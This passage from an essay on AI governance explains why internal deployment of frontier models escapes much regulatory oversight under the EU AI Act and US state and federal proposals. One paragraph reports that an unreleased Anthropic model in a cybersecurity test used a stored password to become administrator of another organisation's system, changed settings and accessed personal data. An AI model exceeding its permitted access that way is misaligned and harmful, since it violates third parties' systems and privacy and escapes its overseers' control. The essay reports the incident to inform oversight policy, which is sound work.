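
Anthropic says it delayed training by at least six weeks. Until someone confirms this, a writer can report the claim but shouldn't add those weeks to a total of measured delays. Assuming there was no delay would be just as hard to defend.

### Capabilities that matter before their release

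The public release date helps show when customers could benefit from a model or ordinary criminals could misuse it, but it is a poor guide to dangers that arise inside the company. NDTV describes four Anthropic models that reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. One of them, an early version that the public could not yet use, found a stored password while pursuing an impossible task and used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system. It then changed settings and accessed someone's personal data.

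Internal use also affects later releases. Kwon and Casper call it "upstream" of public deployment because a company can use its best model to design experiments, write code and train the next one. During a six-month gap between internal use and general release, the model may therefore already be changing what the public gets next.

Kwon and Casper examined how the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws, and a proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, treated internal deployment as of January 2026. They found three gaps, which also make it hard for outsiders to tell when a capability was developed.

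One gap concerns which uses the law covers. The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", which probably includes internal deployment. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company speeding up its commercial AI development should not qualify. The proposed US law defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model the company kept for itself.

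Another gap arises because internal systems keep changing. A public product usually has versions and launch dates, but staff may start using an internal model in a few experiments, then connect it to more tools, train it on the company's code and gradually come to rely on it. No single day is clearly the day of deployment. California and New York require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but a model assessed in January could be substantially different by March. The EU requires a new assessment after a material change but lets the developer judge what is material, so a company could describe each of 20 small changes as immaterial even if together they made the model much more capable.

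Regulators still lack information about models that companies use only internally, and unlike nuclear regulators, they don't have inspectors on site. The EU's detailed Model Report is due only when a company puts the model on the market, so for an internal model, officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. The quarterly summaries in California and New York are confidential and leave out the underlying test data. New York makes large developers register, which tells officials whom to ask but not which models exist. The proposed US law would let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about.

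An outsider can still narrow down when internal use began. It began no earlier than the end of training, unless staff were already using unfinished versions, and no later than the first dated report of employees using the model. Developers could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating in every safety report when training ended, when staff first used the model for real work, and when they first used it to help build another model.
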